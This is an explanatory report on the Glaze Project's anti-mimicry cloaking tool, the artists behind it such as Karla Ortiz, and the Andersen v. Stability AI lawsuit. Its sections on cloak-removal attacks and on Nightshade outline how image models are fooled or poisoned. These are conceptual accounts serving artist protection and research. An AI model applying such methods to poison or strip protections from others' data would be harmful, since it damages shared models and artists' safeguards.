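# The Glaze Project and the artists suing Stability AI: Karla Ortiz, "Musa Victoriosa" and Andersen v. Stability AI

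## How artists came to the researchers and to the courts, 2022 to January 2023

The Glaze Project is a research group at the University of Chicago, led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao, that makes free software to stop AI models from copying artists' styles. *Andersen v. Stability AI* is a lawsuit that three artists filed in federal court in San Francisco in January 2023 against companies behind image generators, AI models that make pictures from written descriptions. The software and the lawsuit grew out of the same few months of 2022, and some people worked on both. The best known of them is the painter Karla Ortiz, who helped Zhao's team build Glaze, its first tool for artists, and was one of the original plaintiffs.

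The San Francisco company Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July 2022. In August, the London company Stability AI released its own, Stable Diffusion, as a free download. By September, Midjourney was reporting more than 2.7 million users.

### How a generator copies a style

Image generators are trained on pictures paired with captions. Stable Diffusion's pairs came from LAION-5B, a public index of about five billion web images and their attached text. A German nonprofit compiled the index with money from Stability AI. It removed pairs whose captions were very short or did not match the picture, but did not filter for copyright.

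*Glaze*, the research paper behind the tool (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), describes how the generator is then trained. A program called a feature extractor turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, Φ(*x*), that represents its visual features. The generator takes the caption *s* and predicts those numbers, G(*s*). Training repeatedly adjusts the generator's internal settings, across the whole collection, so that G(*s*) comes to match Φ(*x*). When a user later types a prompt, the generator predicts the numbers for those words, and a decoder turns them into a picture. An artist's name in a caption is processed like any other word, so if it keeps appearing with paintings that look alike, the generator learns to associate the name with that look.

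That makes the crudest form of style mimicry (using a generator to make pictures in a particular artist's style without consent) as easy as typing the artist's name. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and wizards, had a lot of work online labelled with his name, which became shorthand for a kind of fantasy picture. *Poisoning the machine*, in University of Chicago Magazine, reports that his name was used on Midjourney up to 150,000 times a month. In February 2023, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in *This tool could protect artists from AI-generated art that steals their style* that he was getting far fewer requests for covers from first-time fantasy authors.

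Typing an artist's name into a prompt tends to fail for artists with less work online. Users can instead fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a small set of images. As few as 20 pieces by one artist are enough, and Shan and colleagues found that the process took an average of 18.3 minutes on a consumer graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and shared the model for free.

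Fine-tuning also gets around the obvious remedy for name prompts. In November 2022 Stability AI released a version of Stable Diffusion in which Rutkowski's name no longer produced his style. When users complained, the company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, reassured them that they could customise the model themselves. In a forum post that Hill quotes, one user replied that "training on greg won't be too difficult".

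Kelly McKernan, a painter in Tennessee, was far less famous than Rutkowski, but people were still using McKernan's name to generate images. McKernan paints nymph-like women in acid colours and had posted work on the art-sharing site DeviantArt for twenty years, according to a legal commentary by Emma Quinn. In August 2022 a website recommended "Kelly McKernan" as a term for making pictures in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*. McKernan later found the name in more than 12,000 public Midjourney prompts, according to RealClearBooks' *Is A.I. Art Stealing from Artists?* (2023), an extract from *The New Yorker*.

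In slides for a 2023 security conference, Shan and colleagues counted over 50 McKernan paintings in LAION-5B. Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz (2023) put the number at "over thirty" in *Class Action Complaint*. The two figures are compatible because the lawyers were setting a minimum and counting only works in which McKernan owns a copyright. It is harder to establish how much the copying cost McKernan. Zhao said on a University of Chicago podcast that within a year the painter went from a comfortable living to worrying about rent. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and other things may have contributed. But McKernan lived on commissions and print sales, and the samples posted online to attract buyers were also the material used for copies.

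### Karla Ortiz and the argument from consent

Ortiz is a Puerto Rican concept artist who lives in San Francisco. Concept artists draw the first designs for characters and settings in films and games. Ortiz designed the hero's costume for Marvel's *Doctor Strange* and worked on *Black Panther*, *Avengers: Infinity War* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Galleries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Paris have shown her own paintings.

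Ortiz first encountered AI pictures in April 2022, on a website called Weird and Wonderful AI Art, as she later told a US Senate subcommittee (Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*). The site showed generated "studies" under the names of living artists, some of them her friends. She was curious at first and wrote to the friends, none of whom had heard of the site. When they asked its operators to remove the artists who objected, nobody answered. That August and September she looked into the training data behind the big generators and concluded that it included almost all of her work. The complaint gives the figure as "at least twelve" works and refers to a search of LAION-Aesthetics, a smaller selection of better-looking images, which may explain the difference.

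Karla Ortiz told ABC News that the matter "all boils down to consent", in *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. Speaking to the Senate in July 2023, she demanded credit and compensation as well as consent, and said that she was not fundamentally opposed to generative AI. She wanted an opt-in rule, under which a company may train on a work only if its owner has agreed beforehand.

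Companies preferred opt-out, which lets them use work unless its owner objects. Ortiz argued that an objection usually comes too late, because removing one artist's work from a large trained model is close to impossible without destroying the model and starting again. Opt-out also leaves each artist to watch every company, every new version and every stranger who reposts a picture. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on her more sweeping claim that a model "cannot create anything it has not already seen", because a company can take work without asking even if the model's output is original.

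### Fawkes, an email and a town hall

Zhao runs SAND Lab with his wife, the computer scientist Heather Zheng. Before 2022 they worked on security and privacy. One of their tools, Fawkes, slightly alters photographs of a person's face so that facial recognition systems fail to identify the person. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator with a doctorate in veterinary sciences, found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect the photographs of herself on her website. She emailed the lab to ask if it could protect her art as well.

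It could not. Other artists were writing with the same question and were also told no at first, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. The researchers did not see the problem. Zhao told University of Chicago Magazine that his reaction was, "Why does art need protection?"

Published accounts disagree about when artists first contacted the researchers. WTTW News, a Chicago broadcaster, gave 2020, which fits the work on Fawkes but not the artists' approach, because Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were not public until 2022. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), Van Deun's email had arrived by June 2022. The researchers' own paper and slides date the first contact to September 2022, and the slides put the artists' online town hall in November.

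Real contact most likely began in September. Van Deun may well have first emailed a few months earlier without result, because University of Chicago Magazine reports that Zhao was puzzled and got back to her only in the autumn. The November date for the town hall seems well supported. Chicago magazine puts the meeting four months before Glaze's release in March 2023, and Rutkowski told the meeting that fans had begun warning him roughly three months earlier, which matches the release of Stable Diffusion in August.

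The Concept Art Association, an advocacy group for artists in the entertainment industry, organised the town hall, and Ortiz, a board member, hosted it. Around 500 people were on the call. Ortiz showed a chart of the main generators and where their training data came from. She described what she called data laundering, in which a nonprofit gathers images in the name of research and a company then uses them for profit. She credits the term to the technologist Andy Baio. Rutkowski said that a search for his name now brought up "fake works, signed by my name". Others talked about lost jobs.

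Van Deun had told the lab about the meeting, guessing that its researchers would want to work on the problem once they heard it described. Zheng listened while cooking dinner and was shocked. When the hosts took questions, Zhao was first in line and offered the lab's help. He suggested a tool that would turn art into digital junk once someone scraped it into a dataset, and a gentler one that would track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model so that the artist could be paid. Chicago magazine quotes Ortiz's request that if someone used her name as a prompt, "bananas would come out". The lab started work on Glaze in December.

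### The lobbying fund

Artists also flooded ArtStation, a portfolio site that allowed AI pictures, with images reading "No to AI Generated Images". Shan and colleagues date this protest to November 2022, but Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest* dates its start to mid-December, after an artist posted a complaint on 9 December.

The researchers make a more important error in the same passage of the Glaze paper, where they write that the Concept Art Association raised over $200,000 to fight AI art "and filed a class action lawsuit". The association did raise the money, but not for the lawsuit, and it was not a plaintiff.

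The Concept Art Association's appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, went up in December 2022 with an itemised budget of $270,000. A full-time lobbyist in Washington was to cost $187,500 and an employee to run policy and publicity $40,000. Most of the rest would go on payroll tax, travel, an event for legislators, memberships and fundraising fees. The items account for the full $270,000 and include nothing for litigation. Even the second-year budget has only $5,000 in legal fees, for answering government agencies' requests for comment. These budgets show only what the association planned to spend, but Hill also reported in February 2023, a month after the suit began, that the money was to hire a lobbying firm. The association wanted Congress to update copyright and privacy law, and AI companies to take artists' work out of their models and make opt-in the standard. People probably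 confused the appeal with the lawsuit because Ortiz sat on the association's board and was also suing in her own name.

### The complaint of 13 January 2023

Bloomberg Government's *First AI Art Generator Lawsuits Threaten Future of Emerging Tech* (2023) called the lawsuit "first-of-its-kind". The case is named after Sarah Andersen, who draws the web comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, because she is listed first on the complaint, ahead of McKernan and Ortiz. Shan and colleagues call Ortiz the "lead plaintiff", and she was the most visible of the three in the campaign around Glaze, but the court record gives all three the same status, as "individual and representative plaintiffs". Only Andersen listed copyright registrations, for sixteen collections of her work, although US law generally requires the owner of an American work to register it before suing for infringement.

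The artists' lawyers were the Joseph Saveri Law Firm of San Francisco and Matthew Butterick of Los Angeles, who had already sued over GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes computer code. The defendants were two Stability AI companies, Midjourney, and DeviantArt, which had launched a generator based on Stable Diffusion in November 2022. The artists proposed a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of a larger group that a judge must approve. The proposed group was everyone in the United States who owned a copyright in any work used to train the defendants' products. They asked for damages and an order to stop the defendants' conduct.

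The artists alleged that the companies had infringed copyright by downloading and training on the images, and were liable for the imitations their users made. They also alleged that the companies had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by removing information that identifies a work's owner. A claim under the right of publicity, which protects a person's name from commercial use, concerned prompts "in the style of" a named artist. The artists also claimed unfair competition, and accused DeviantArt of betraying its members by ignoring terms of service that barred commercial use of their art.

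Much of the complaint rests on a theory of how Stable Diffusion works. Developers add random noise to a training image until nothing recognisable is left, then train the model to reverse the process, which is called diffusion. Andersen and her co-plaintiffs argued that a model able to rebuild a picture from noise must contain a compressed copy of it, much as a JPEG file does, and that each new image is a blend of such copies. They called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". On this theory, every output would be a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may authorise.

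The collage metaphor goes too far. The plaintiffs conceded that an output is unlikely to closely match any particular training image. Training, as Shan and colleagues describe it, adjusts one set of values to fit all the images together rather than storing separate instructions for recreating each one. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel also rejects the metaphor in *Elements of Style*, though he doesn't side with the companies on the larger question, because he thinks the slogan that nobody can copyright a style is probably wrong. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models keep near-copies of some images. Ortiz cited a study from the University of Maryland and New York University in which about 1.88% of generated pictures closely reproduced training images.

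Stability AI replied that the suit rested on "a misunderstanding of how generative AI technology works". Even if it did, that did not answer the plaintiffs' simplest allegation, that the company had copied billions of images to train on them. That allegation does not depend on what the finished model contains. The companies' likely defence to it was fair use, which permits some copying without permission, and the plaintiffs expected this. Jeanne Fromer, a professor of intellectual property law at New York University, told Hill that the companies might have a strong argument, because human artists also learn by taking in existing work. She added that people who care about protecting a profession might still want to side with the artists.

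## Building Glaze with Karla Ortiz and releasing "Musa Victoriosa", 2023

By February 2023, Zhao's team had a working version of Glaze and a paper describing it. The researchers already knew how to mislead a model, but they relied on artists to learn how much damage to a picture a painter would tolerate and how to tell when a copy of someone's style had failed.

### What the artists contributed

Artists told the team how image generators had affected them and their colleagues, and advised on how much a picture could change before its artist would refuse to post it. They also shared the team's survey with their professional organisations, including the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild. Ortiz did more than most, and Chicago magazine reports that she gave the researchers her entire catalogue to test the software on. Shan and colleagues use her as an example in the Glaze paper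 to explain why they trusted artists' judgement over automatic scores, arguing that no formula can settle a question like "Did this AI-art successfully mimic Karla's painting style?"

The survey went out in January 2023, the month Ortiz and her co-plaintiffs sued, and 1,156 artists answered it. Among those who posted work online, 53% had already started posting less or taking work down, or expected to. More than half of that group thought this would seriously hurt their careers, so a tool that only helped them hide their art would have been little use to them. Just over half of the artists were interested in measures such as joining a class action.

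The Glaze team used artists' feedback to set the software's limit on visible change. They showed each artist three pairs of pictures, each with an original and an altered version, and asked whether the artist would post the altered one on their website. At a visibility limit of 0.05, more than 92% were willing. Lowering the limit to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%, so the team used 0.05 in its experiments. Almost a third would have accepted 0.2, at which anyone can see the change. Many were already reducing the quality of their online pictures with watermarks or low resolution.

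The other plaintiffs had smaller documented roles. The slides for the team's 2023 conference talk list Sarah Andersen (misspelled "Anderson") as a collaborator, along with Jingna Zhang, a photographer who joined the lawsuit later. Both let the project show Glazed samples of their work on its website. Kelly McKernan is not listed as a collaborator, but the talk opened with McKernan's career as an example of the harm, and a later slide names McKernan among the artists in the community around the tool. None of this suggests that a plaintiff worked on the algorithm, which Shawn Shan, a doctoral student, coded.

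### How Glaze works

The team tried adapting Fawkes, the lab's tool against facial recognition, but artists judged the protection successful only 41% of the time. A facial recognition model mainly records what distinguishes one person from another, so a small change can be enough to cause a misidentification. An image generator must be able to redraw the whole picture, and its features also cover objects, positions and colours. Fawkes could make only small visible changes, and most of them affected things unrelated to style.

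Style is hard to target because nobody has a mathematical definition of it. Glaze therefore uses style transfer, an existing AI technique that repaints a picture in another style while keeping its subject and layout. The differences between the original and the repainted copy are, roughly, the style. Zhao described this to UChicago News as "letting the model teach us" which parts of an image matter (*UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*).

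The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model learns as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock. Glaze first chooses a target style. It runs the artist's pictures through a feature extractor and averages the resulting numbers. It does the same for a large set of well-known styles (1,119 in the paper's experiments) and measures how far each one is from the artist's average. It keeps the styles between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance and picks one at random. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a target too close to the artist's own style would protect it poorly, and one too far away would leave too much visible noise.

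Suppose the choice falls on Pollock. Glaze makes a style-transferred copy of the portrait, with the same sitter in the same pose but in splattered paint. The artist never posts this copy. The program uses it to compute a cloak, a small change to the original's pixels that brings its features close to those of the copy. In symbols, it looks for the cloak δ that makes

Dist( Φ(*x* + δ), Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)) ) as small as possible, subject to |δ| < *p*.

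Here *x* is the original portrait and *T* is the target style. Ω is the style-transfer program, so Ω(*x*, *T*) is the splattered copy. Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist measures the distance between two lists of features. |δ| is how noticeable the cloak is to a person, and *p* is its limit, the 0.05 that artists accepted.

If Φ gave only two numbers, one for style and one for the sitter, the charcoal portrait might be (2, 9) and the Pollock copy (8, 9), to use invented values. The squared distance between them is 36, all of it due to style. Glaze adjusts the portrait's pixels until its features reach, for example, (6, 9), where the squared distance is 4 and any further change would be visible. If Glaze had aimed at a real Pollock with no sitter, at (8, 1), the squared distance would have started at 100, and most of the effort would have gone into disguising the sitter. Real features have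 far more than two numbers and don't separate this neatly, but this is why the repainted copy helps.

In practice, the program minimises the squared distance plus a penalty, α · max(LPIPS(δ) − *p*, 0). LPIPS is a standard measure of how different two images look to people, and α sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero while the cloak stays within the limit *p* and grows once it goes over. The program makes 500 rounds of adjustments, which in the team's tests took a little over a minute per picture on a good graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

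Fine-tuning a model on the cloaked portraits teaches it to link the artist's name with features near 6 instead of 2. When asked for a new picture in that artist's style, the model produces a mixture of charcoal realism and Pollock. Zhao told TechCrunch that the result never fully reaches the target style and does not need to. An image generator's output changes gradually as its features change, so even a partial shift can spoil the imitation.

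Glaze's changes are harder to hide in some kinds of art. Zhao gave the example of an architectural sketch, where clean black lines on white paper leave almost nowhere to hide them. Textured oil paintings are much easier, so Ortiz's oils suited Glaze well, while Andersen's black-and-white cartoons were probably a hard case.

### What the artists' ratings showed

The team tested Glaze on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones. The living artists each supplied between 26 and 34 private pieces, and the researchers checked that none was in the public datasets used to train the generators. For each artist, they fine-tuned a model on most of the works and used it to generate imitations. Human raters judged the results for all four living artists and nine of the historical ones. Each saw four originals beside four imitations and scored the protection on a five-point scale, from "not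 successful at all" to "very successful".

For the living artists, raters judged the protection successful or very successful 94.3% of the time when the model had trained on Glazed work, compared with 4.6% when it had trained on unprotected work. The results for historical artists were almost the same, although the models had already learned their styles. Glaze also worked against scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains models on customers' pictures. When the team tried to defeat its own cloaks, the protection's success rate stayed above 85%.

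The raters were artists who had heard of the survey through colleagues, and most had reason to want Glaze to work. But they did not approve everything, as the 4.6% success rate for unprotected work shows. Their standard for success is more of a problem, because they gave Glaze credit when an imitation was simply ugly. Several also told the team that they could tell AI copies from originals on close inspection, but doubted that the public could. A customer who wants a cheap book cover may accept a picture that a painter would reject.

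A follow-up survey of 151 volunteers from the first group considered artists who had been posting for years. When only a quarter of the works in the training set were cloaked, respondents still rated the protection successful 87.2% of the time. That was encouraging for artists like Greg Rutkowski, who told Hill he planned to start Glazing his work. Reaching a quarter takes time, though. Among artists with work already online, just over 40% expected to post enough in a year for new pieces to make up a fifth of the total. A copyist can also ignore the new work and train a model only on the old, which Shan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for established artists.

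### "Musa Victoriosa" and the release

Ortiz painted *Musa Victoriosa*, or "victorious muse", to be the first artwork released publicly under Glaze protection. ABC News describes it as an oil painting of a woman on a podium, staring at the viewer, with a scarlet cloak across her chest and one arm holding up a laurel crown. Ortiz posted the Glazed version on Twitter in March 2023, soon after Zhao announced the software. On 16 March, *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’* (Thacker, 2023) included part of the painting, captioned as the "first painting released to the world that utilizes Glaze".

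Artists responded immediately and enthusiastically. The team's slides list 4.8 million views for the "original tweet", but it is unclear from them whether Ortiz or the lab posted it. The painting now hangs in the lab. Glaze also met hostility. Someone anonymously reported it to a list of viruses, and computers began to flag the download as malware. Zhao blamed "tech bros", but nobody has established who did it.

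People also tried to defeat the cloak. One attempt, tested on *Musa Victoriosa*, used PEZ, a technique that can imitate a style from a single original image. The Glaze paper prints the Glazed painting beside the picture PEZ produced from it and concludes from initial tests that Glaze resisted the attack. The evidence is thin because the paper shows only one painting, with no artists' ratings and no PEZ imitation of the uncloaked original for comparison. PEZ might have imitated the original badly too.

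The first release was a free beta for Windows and Mac that ran on the artist's own computer and sent no art back to the university. The team kept the code closed to hinder attackers, which also made it harder for outside researchers to check the team's results. Processing one picture at the highest quality took about an hour on a laptop, according to Thacker. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who had tested early versions, told Scientific American that cloaking an image could take hours and that she sometimes noticed the changes in her own work. She called them a "necessary sacrifice".

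Artists' complaints shaped the next versions. Glaze 1.0, released on 28 June 2023, moved the changes to parts of a picture where people were less likely to notice them and worked better on flat colour, which helped with comics and anime. After learning that many artists worked mainly on phones and tablets, the researchers opened WebGlaze in August, a free online service that runs Glaze on rented servers. Access is by invitation only, and artists who use generative AI are not eligible. The same month, the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award and the Internet Defense Prize at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

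People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, a million times by July, and over five million times by March 2025. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade, the lab's later data-poisoning tool. Download counts measure interest, but not how many artists use the software, since one person may download several versions and never cloak a picture.

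### Later tests and the team's replies

Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Glaze would be future-proof. They wanted to protect artists while the law caught up. At the launch, Zhao argued that if removing a cloak took enough computing power, most people copying styles at home would give up.

IMPRESS, the first published method for removing cloaks, appeared before the end of 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the IMPRESS code and reported several limitations, including poor results on contemporary artists. But Zhao conceded to Scientific American that at least one academic attack had partly compromised the cloak. Jinghui Chen, one of the researchers behind IMPRESS, told ABC News that as AI gets stronger, such tools "will become weaker and weaker".

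In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues published a more damaging test, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tried Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists, five of them living, and concluded that people with little skill could get past all three using software that already existed when the tools came out. If so, Zhao's argument about cost fails for the version of Glaze they tested. Even when nobody was trying to defeat it, Glaze did worse than in its makers' evaluation, because small differences in how a copyist trains the model weakened the protection.

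The raters in that study were paid online workers. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help expose the limits of tools they relied on, although a few agreed that the imitations of their styles had worked. Ten artists is a small sample, and the workers may have missed things a painter would catch, but the workers are closer to the people who buy book covers. The Glaze team's tests also confirmed that the attack significantly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on Glaze 2.0.

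The researchers had shared their findings before publishing, and the Glaze team released Glaze 2.1 to counter this attack. The team later tested 2.1 against the researchers' code, which produced better images than the team's reconstruction of the attack had. The team still described 2.1 as stronger than earlier versions, but said that results varied considerably between artists. Pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, such as cartoons and anime, remained the most vulnerable.

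The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" that could lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team replied that antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters are also imperfect but useful, and that artists understand the risk and will re-Glaze their pictures when necessary. However, updating a firewall protects the same computer from then on, while updating Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone has already downloaded. For artists who have to post anyway, a cloak that stops some copyists is still better than nothing, though it takes some time and reduces image quality somewhat. The warning matters more for artists who would otherwise have held work back, and Glaze was meant to make people like them feel safe enough to share it.

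In their 2025 paper *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented a program that detects and removes the changes made by both Glaze and Nightshade. Its most quoted result, 99.98% accuracy, applies only to detecting Nightshade, but the weakness they found in Glaze is still serious. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur from one image to the next, so a program can learn to recognise them. This is hard to reconcile with the Glaze website's claim that the cloak is different on each piece and difficult to reverse-engineer.

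Research on cloaking has since examined how protection differs between individual pictures. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) found that protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs with different random starting points. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with others, so a method with a good average can still leave many works barely protected. Glaze has checked its own output since the beta and warned users when a cloak seemed too weak. PATINA, the tool in the new study, goes further by predicting how well a picture will be protected after someone tries to strip the cloak. If no available setting is likely to be good enough, it warns the artist before the picture goes online. The study does not settle which protection methods, if any, can survive the strongest removal techniques.

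## The lawsuit and the wider artists' campaign, 2023 to 2024

While Zhao's team was improving Glaze in 2023, the lawsuit lost most of its claims. The companies had asked Judge William Orrick to dismiss the complaint before either side handed over evidence. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. In his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 30 October 2023), Orrick called the complaint "defective in numerous respects" and let only Sarah Andersen's claim proceed that Stability AI had infringed her copyrights by copying her work to train Stable Diffusion.

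### The ruling of October 2023

Karla Ortiz and Kelly McKernan lost their copyright claims because neither had registered their images with the US Copyright Office. At a hearing in July, their lawyers told Judge Orrick that they were not asserting copyright claims for either artist, and he dismissed those claims permanently, regardless of whether anyone had copied the paintings. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Case Update* (2023) is by a critic of the registration rule who had called for its abolition in a law review in 2019.

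Andersen had registered her work, and her evidence of copying was a search for her name on Have I Been Trained, a website that searches the LAION datasets. The companies wanted her to list each registered work they had allegedly used. Orrick did not require this. Because five billion images had been scraped, he thought it reasonable to infer that they included everything in her registered collections that had been online. Stability disputed the facts but accepted that Orrick could not settle them yet.

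The companies disputed the artists' theory that Stable Diffusion is a collage of compressed pictures. They argued that nobody could compress five billion images into a working program, and they pointed to the artists' own concession that outputs rarely match a training image. Orrick told the artists to define "compressed copies" and support the theory with facts. He also doubted that an output could infringe unless it resembled a particular work. The claims against DeviantArt failed because the artists had alleged nothing to show that it took part in the scraping. The claims against Midjourney failed because the artists had not made clear whether it trained its own model or used Stability's.

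Orrick allowed the artists to amend most of the claims he had dismissed. The artists' lawyers said the "core claim" had survived, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023).

### Seven more artists and Runway

The artists tried again on 29 November with the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Seven more plaintiffs joined them: Greg Rutkowski, the photographer Jingna Zhang, the painters Gerald Brom and Gregory Manchess, the comic artists Julia Kaye and Adam Ellis, and Hawke Southworth. The complaint also added a defendant, Runway, a New York company that had worked with Stability on Stable Diffusion.

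Suing Runway let Ortiz make a copyright claim again. She had registered some of her works after the original complaint, too late for a claim against the first three companies but not against a new defendant. McKernan still had no copyright claim, and neither did Rutkowski, whose name was among those people had typed into generators most often.

The new complaint gave a much stronger account of how the copying happened. LAION-5B contains links and captions but no pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures first. The lawyers traced one of Ortiz's pencil drawings, of a serf with greyhounds, from the dataset to her own website, where it had the same caption.

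The artists relied heavily on statements by Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, about what the model contains. He had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those". This can't be literally true. In another interview, Mostaque said there were two billion images and that the file was two to four gigabytes, which leaves one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters of text. There was better evidence that the model could produce near-copies of some images. Nicholas Carlini of Google and other researchers had tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and found 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200, a result that DeviantArt cited in its defence. Carlini's results do not establish that the model had produced near-copies of work by any of the ten artists.

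### The ruling of August 2024

On 12 August 2024, Orrick let all the copyright claims proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). The table shows where each group of claims stood afterwards.

| Claim | Defendants | Artists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | All four companies | Andersen, Brom, Ellis, Kaye, Manchess and Zhang; Ortiz against Runway only | Proceeded |
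| Inducing others to infringe | Stability, Runway | Andersen, Brom, Ellis, Kaye, Manchess and Zhang | Proceeded |
| False endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney | Andersen, Brom, Kaye, Ortiz and Rutkowski | Proceeded |
| Removing or falsifying ownership information | Stability, Midjourney, Runway | All ten | Dismissed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | All four companies | All ten, but only DeviantArt members against DeviantArt | Dismissed, with one more chance to amend |
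| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | DeviantArt members | Dismissed for good |

The artists now argued that a trained model holds their works in mathematical form. On this theory, each copy of Stable Diffusion infringes their copyrights, and giving the model away also distributes their art. Runway replied that the artists had misread the research and had not identified any output substantially similar to a registered work. Orrick thought the theory plausible enough to test. He did not think it mattered that the works might exist only as numbers, and cited a copyright treatise's point that a film is still a film on videotape. A court that accepted the theory might restrict the model itself as well as award damages for past downloads.

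The inducement claim concerns what other people do with a model after they download it. Under Supreme Court precedent, a company that sells a product with lawful uses, such as a video recorder, is liable only if it took active steps to encourage infringement. Knowing that some buyers will infringe is not enough. Stability argued that one remark by Mostaque did not show intent to encourage infringement. Orrick thought the video recorder was a poor comparison, because the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built largely from copyrighted works and draws on them whenever it runs. He left for later the question of whether the model reproduced training images because of a glitch, as Stability claimed, or by design, as the artists claimed. Runway objected that it had not made the remark, but Orrick found it enough that Runway had allegedly helped to train the model and then distributed it.

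DeviantArt's position was different because it had only built a service on a model that others had trained. It warned that if this was infringement, millions of people who had downloaded the same software were infringers too. It also asked Orrick to find fair use straight away, arguing that the dataset was huge and that no outputs resembled the artists' works. He refused because fair use depends on evidence about how the product works, and nobody had produced any yet.

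The claims against Midjourney arose from a list of 4,700 artists' names that its chief executive, David Holz, had posted to promote the styles the generator could produce. The list included five of the plaintiffs. They claimed false endorsement, arguing that the list and a public showcase of users' pictures, which displayed some of their names, would lead customers to think they had approved the product. Midjourney said that the names came from Wikipedia and *Magic: The Gathering*, and that the First Amendment protected its use of them. Orrick left the question of whether customers would be misled to a later stage of the case.

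The same five artists also made a claim over trade dress, the distinctive look of a product or body of work, which trademark law protects against confusing imitation. Their argument relied on CLIP, the component of a generator that matches words to images. They called it a trade dress database because it links artists' names to particular looks. They had to specify the elements of each look. Andersen's included a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt, drawn simply and often in black and white. Ortiz's mixed classical realism and impressionism, often with fantastical or macabre subjects.

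Midjourney objected that such descriptions were far too broad. Orrick agreed that nobody can own "gritty fantasy paintings", but he let the claim proceed because the artists had combined the descriptions with examples, the list of names and their account of CLIP. He also acknowledged a trademark treatise's warning that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to protecting an artist's style. Andersen probably has a better chance than Ortiz on this claim, because she can point to a recurring character, while the description of Ortiz's work would fit many other painters.

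The artists lost one claim because of a ruling in another case brought by the same lawyers, over GitHub Copilot. A different judge had ruled in that case that removing ownership information is unlawful only when the resulting copy is identical to the original. Orrick called the law unsettled but followed that ruling, and the artists had not alleged an identical copy of any of their works. McKernan and Southworth had no remaining claims of their own, although they could try to rewrite the unjust enrichment claim. The artists filed another amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*.

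The August ruling allowed the artists to proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, after more than 18 months in which the case had barely moved. Some supporters treated the ruling as a victory, but Matthew Butterick wrote of his own case in *The end of the beginning*, "No, this doesn't mean we win." The lawyer Barry Sookman also stressed that plaintiffs have to show little to reach discovery, and that Orrick had not ruled on the merits of fair use.

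### What Glaze and the lawsuit could each do

In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues hoped that their tools would "provide some protection to artists while longer term (legal, regulatory) efforts take hold". Glaze is meant to hinder future imitation of a style, which copyright does not protect as such, whereas the artists sued mainly over past copying of particular works. Only their trade dress claim concerned style.

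An artist can use Glaze without a copyright registration, a lawyer or an American address. McKernan could have Glazed a new painting on the day Orrick dismissed the copyright claim. But Glaze doesn't protect the paintings already in LAION-5B. A successful class action could bring money or a court order for artists who had never heard of the case. However, the proposed classes mostly covered people in the United States, and the claims over copying from LAION covered only owners of registered works. Winning those claims wouldn't directly stop someone at home from fine-tuning a model on twenty of McKernan's pictures, which Glaze was designed to hinder.

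Hönig and colleagues published their attack on Glaze two months before Orrick allowed the lawsuit to proceed to discovery in August 2024.

### Nightshade

The lab aimed its next tool at the companies that train large models. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) described a form of data poisoning, which means altering images so that a model trained on them makes mistakes. Unlike Glaze, which is meant to spoil one person's copy of one artist's style, Nightshade is meant to damage the underlying model for everyone who uses it, for example by making it draw a cat when asked for a dog.

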